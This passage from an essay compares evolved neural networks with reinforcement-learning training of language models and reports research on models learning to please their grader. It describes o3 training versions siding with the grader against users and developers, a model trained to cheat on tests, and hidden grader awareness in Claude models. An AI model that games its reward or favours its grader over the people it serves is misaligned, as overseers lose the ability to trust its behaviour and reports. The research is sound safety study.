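The researchers compare log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), in their coding-style tests because percentages understate changes near 0 or 100. On this scale, the difference in the table grows from about 0.7 to 4.2.

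The trend also appeared on average across 14 programming tests about harmless matters of style. Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, developers and a made-up European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, whereas a model that had simply become easier to influence would have shifted in every comparison. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

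This is good evidence that one long RL run made a model more sensitive to what it believed its grader rewards. It covers several versions from a single run, mostly on programming tasks, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The tested versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. As a side effect, both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its original level, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often.

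Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was helping it earn reward.

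Neuroevolution has no comparable finding. Reward-seeking in this sense requires a network that can form beliefs about a grader, and an evolved walker or Atari player has no such beliefs. Someone who predicted the risks of language models only from evolved agents would expect exploits of the score but could easily miss this kind of reward-seeking.

### Why a trait spreads during training

In a genetic algorithm, whole networks compete. Gradient training usually has only one network, so the competitors must be inside it. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing models by their "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what a model does. The essay draws on a "behavioral selection model", in which these patterns gain or lose influence through selection. Such patterns could include a habit of checking one's work or of guessing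 what the grader wants.

Soubki and colleagues tested how an unrewarded trait spreads in a case simple enough to calculate exactly. They used GRPO to adjust a table of probabilities for 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. The reward depended on each answer's quality, and some answers also carried a mark that did not affect the reward. The mark spread when it was more common among good answers and became rarer when it was more common among bad ones. If no answer carried the mark, it could not spread. A genetic algorithm would also spread a mark that its best individuals happened to carry.

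Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to measure these pressures in real training. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several RL setups and models.

Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. It helps reward-seeking take over in the toy model of *Physics of RL*, and a simple calculation shows how it could. Suppose that guessing what the grader wants starts out 1,000 times rarer than a trick that works in only one environment, and that each round of training doubles the weight of every pattern that earned reward in that round. After 20 rounds in one environment, both patterns have doubled 20 times, so guessing is still 1,000 times rarer. If the 20 rounds are split evenly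 among ten environments, each with its own trick, every trick doubles only twice while guessing doubles 20 times and ends up about 260 times as common as any one trick.

In the model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it takes over. The boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Real habits won't carry over from one environment to another as perfectly as they do in the model.

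This reasoning does not depend on gradients, so it should also hold for an evolving population. But classic neuroevolution would rarely have shown the effect, because researchers typically evolved each agent for a single task, where a narrow trick works as well as a general strategy.

The starting point also matters more for language models, which begin RL with many tendencies from pretraining. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the tendencies a model has before RL shape what RL strengthens. These can include tendencies developers don't want to strengthen.

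### Do the details of the optimizer matter?

Some people who worry about advanced AI argue that details such as sexual reproduction, junk DNA and the exact form of the update hardly matter. They reason that evolution and gradient descent both keep whatever scores well, and that neither ensures that the resulting agent wants what the score was meant to measure. Their example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people use contraception and eat food that is bad for them, because selection gave them desires that used to go along with having descendants.

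The experiments support a limited version of this argument. The networks that alternated between eating and not eating, and the RL agent that ran to the right, both scored well by following the wrong rule. So a high score doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the intended goal, whether it was evolved or trained by gradient descent. But we can conclude from the argument only that something may go wrong. We can't use it to predict which drives a model will have, since those depend on factors such as the starting network, the variety of tasks and whether agents compete.

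Others reply that the differences are too large for the inference to hold. Natural selection acts on genes, which affect behaviour only indirectly, whereas gradient descent changes the weights themselves. Gradient descent can also learn from every episode instead of once per generation, and it can combine what it learns from many episodes in one model. Developers can also change the data and the reward when they notice a problem, train a model against adversaries and read its written reasoning.

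Critics often object that repeating a crude process faster doesn't make it more precise, since developers still can't give a model a chosen value or check which values it has. Defenders answer that speed helps because developers can correct mistakes sooner. If a model does something harmful but not catastrophic, they can immediately add many training examples against it, whereas a breeder would have to wait dozens of generations for suitable mutations to spread.

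Most of these differences, like those Byrnes and Pope raise in their objections, distinguish AI training from biological evolution but not from neuroevolution. ES changes the weights directly, learns from single episodes and combines the results of many mutants. Researchers could even use it to train a language model and read the model's reasoning. These differences therefore give more reason to distrust analogies with human history than to dismiss experiments on evolved networks.

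The experiments also suggest that correcting problems as they appear can be difficult. Krcah's second scoring rule led to a new exploit, and Ofria needed three attempts to stop his organisms from getting around the test. Both could see what had gone wrong by watching, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model might respond to correction by learning what graders reward in that particular setting, while its tendency to follow graders stays the same.

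A third group considers selective breeding a better comparison than natural selection, because developers choose both the environment and the score. A breeder can keep selecting for the same trait, whereas the traits that natural selection favours change with the environment. In England, natural selection favoured light-coloured moths, then dark ones when soot blackened the cities, and light ones again when the air cleared. People bred dogs to live with them, and dogs are on the whole friendly to humans, which gives some reason to expect that training can produce the behaviour it selects for.

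Breeding is certainly the right comparison for neuroevolution, since the program copies the top scorers on a chosen measure, but this makes the comparison less reassuring. Sims bred creatures for speed, scoring each with one number after ten seconds, and got towers that fell over. Dog owners judge their dogs on many things over many years, so they would soon notice a dog that behaved well only when it was being measured. RL on language models probably lies between the two, because its graders use more than one number but cover only a small part of what a model does.

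Dogs also can't understand what their breeders are looking for. Supporters of the breeding comparison count it as an advantage of gradient descent that it can give a model complex concepts, including what people want from it. But the same ability lets a model form a concept of its grader, and in the o3 run the grader's preferences gained influence as training went on.
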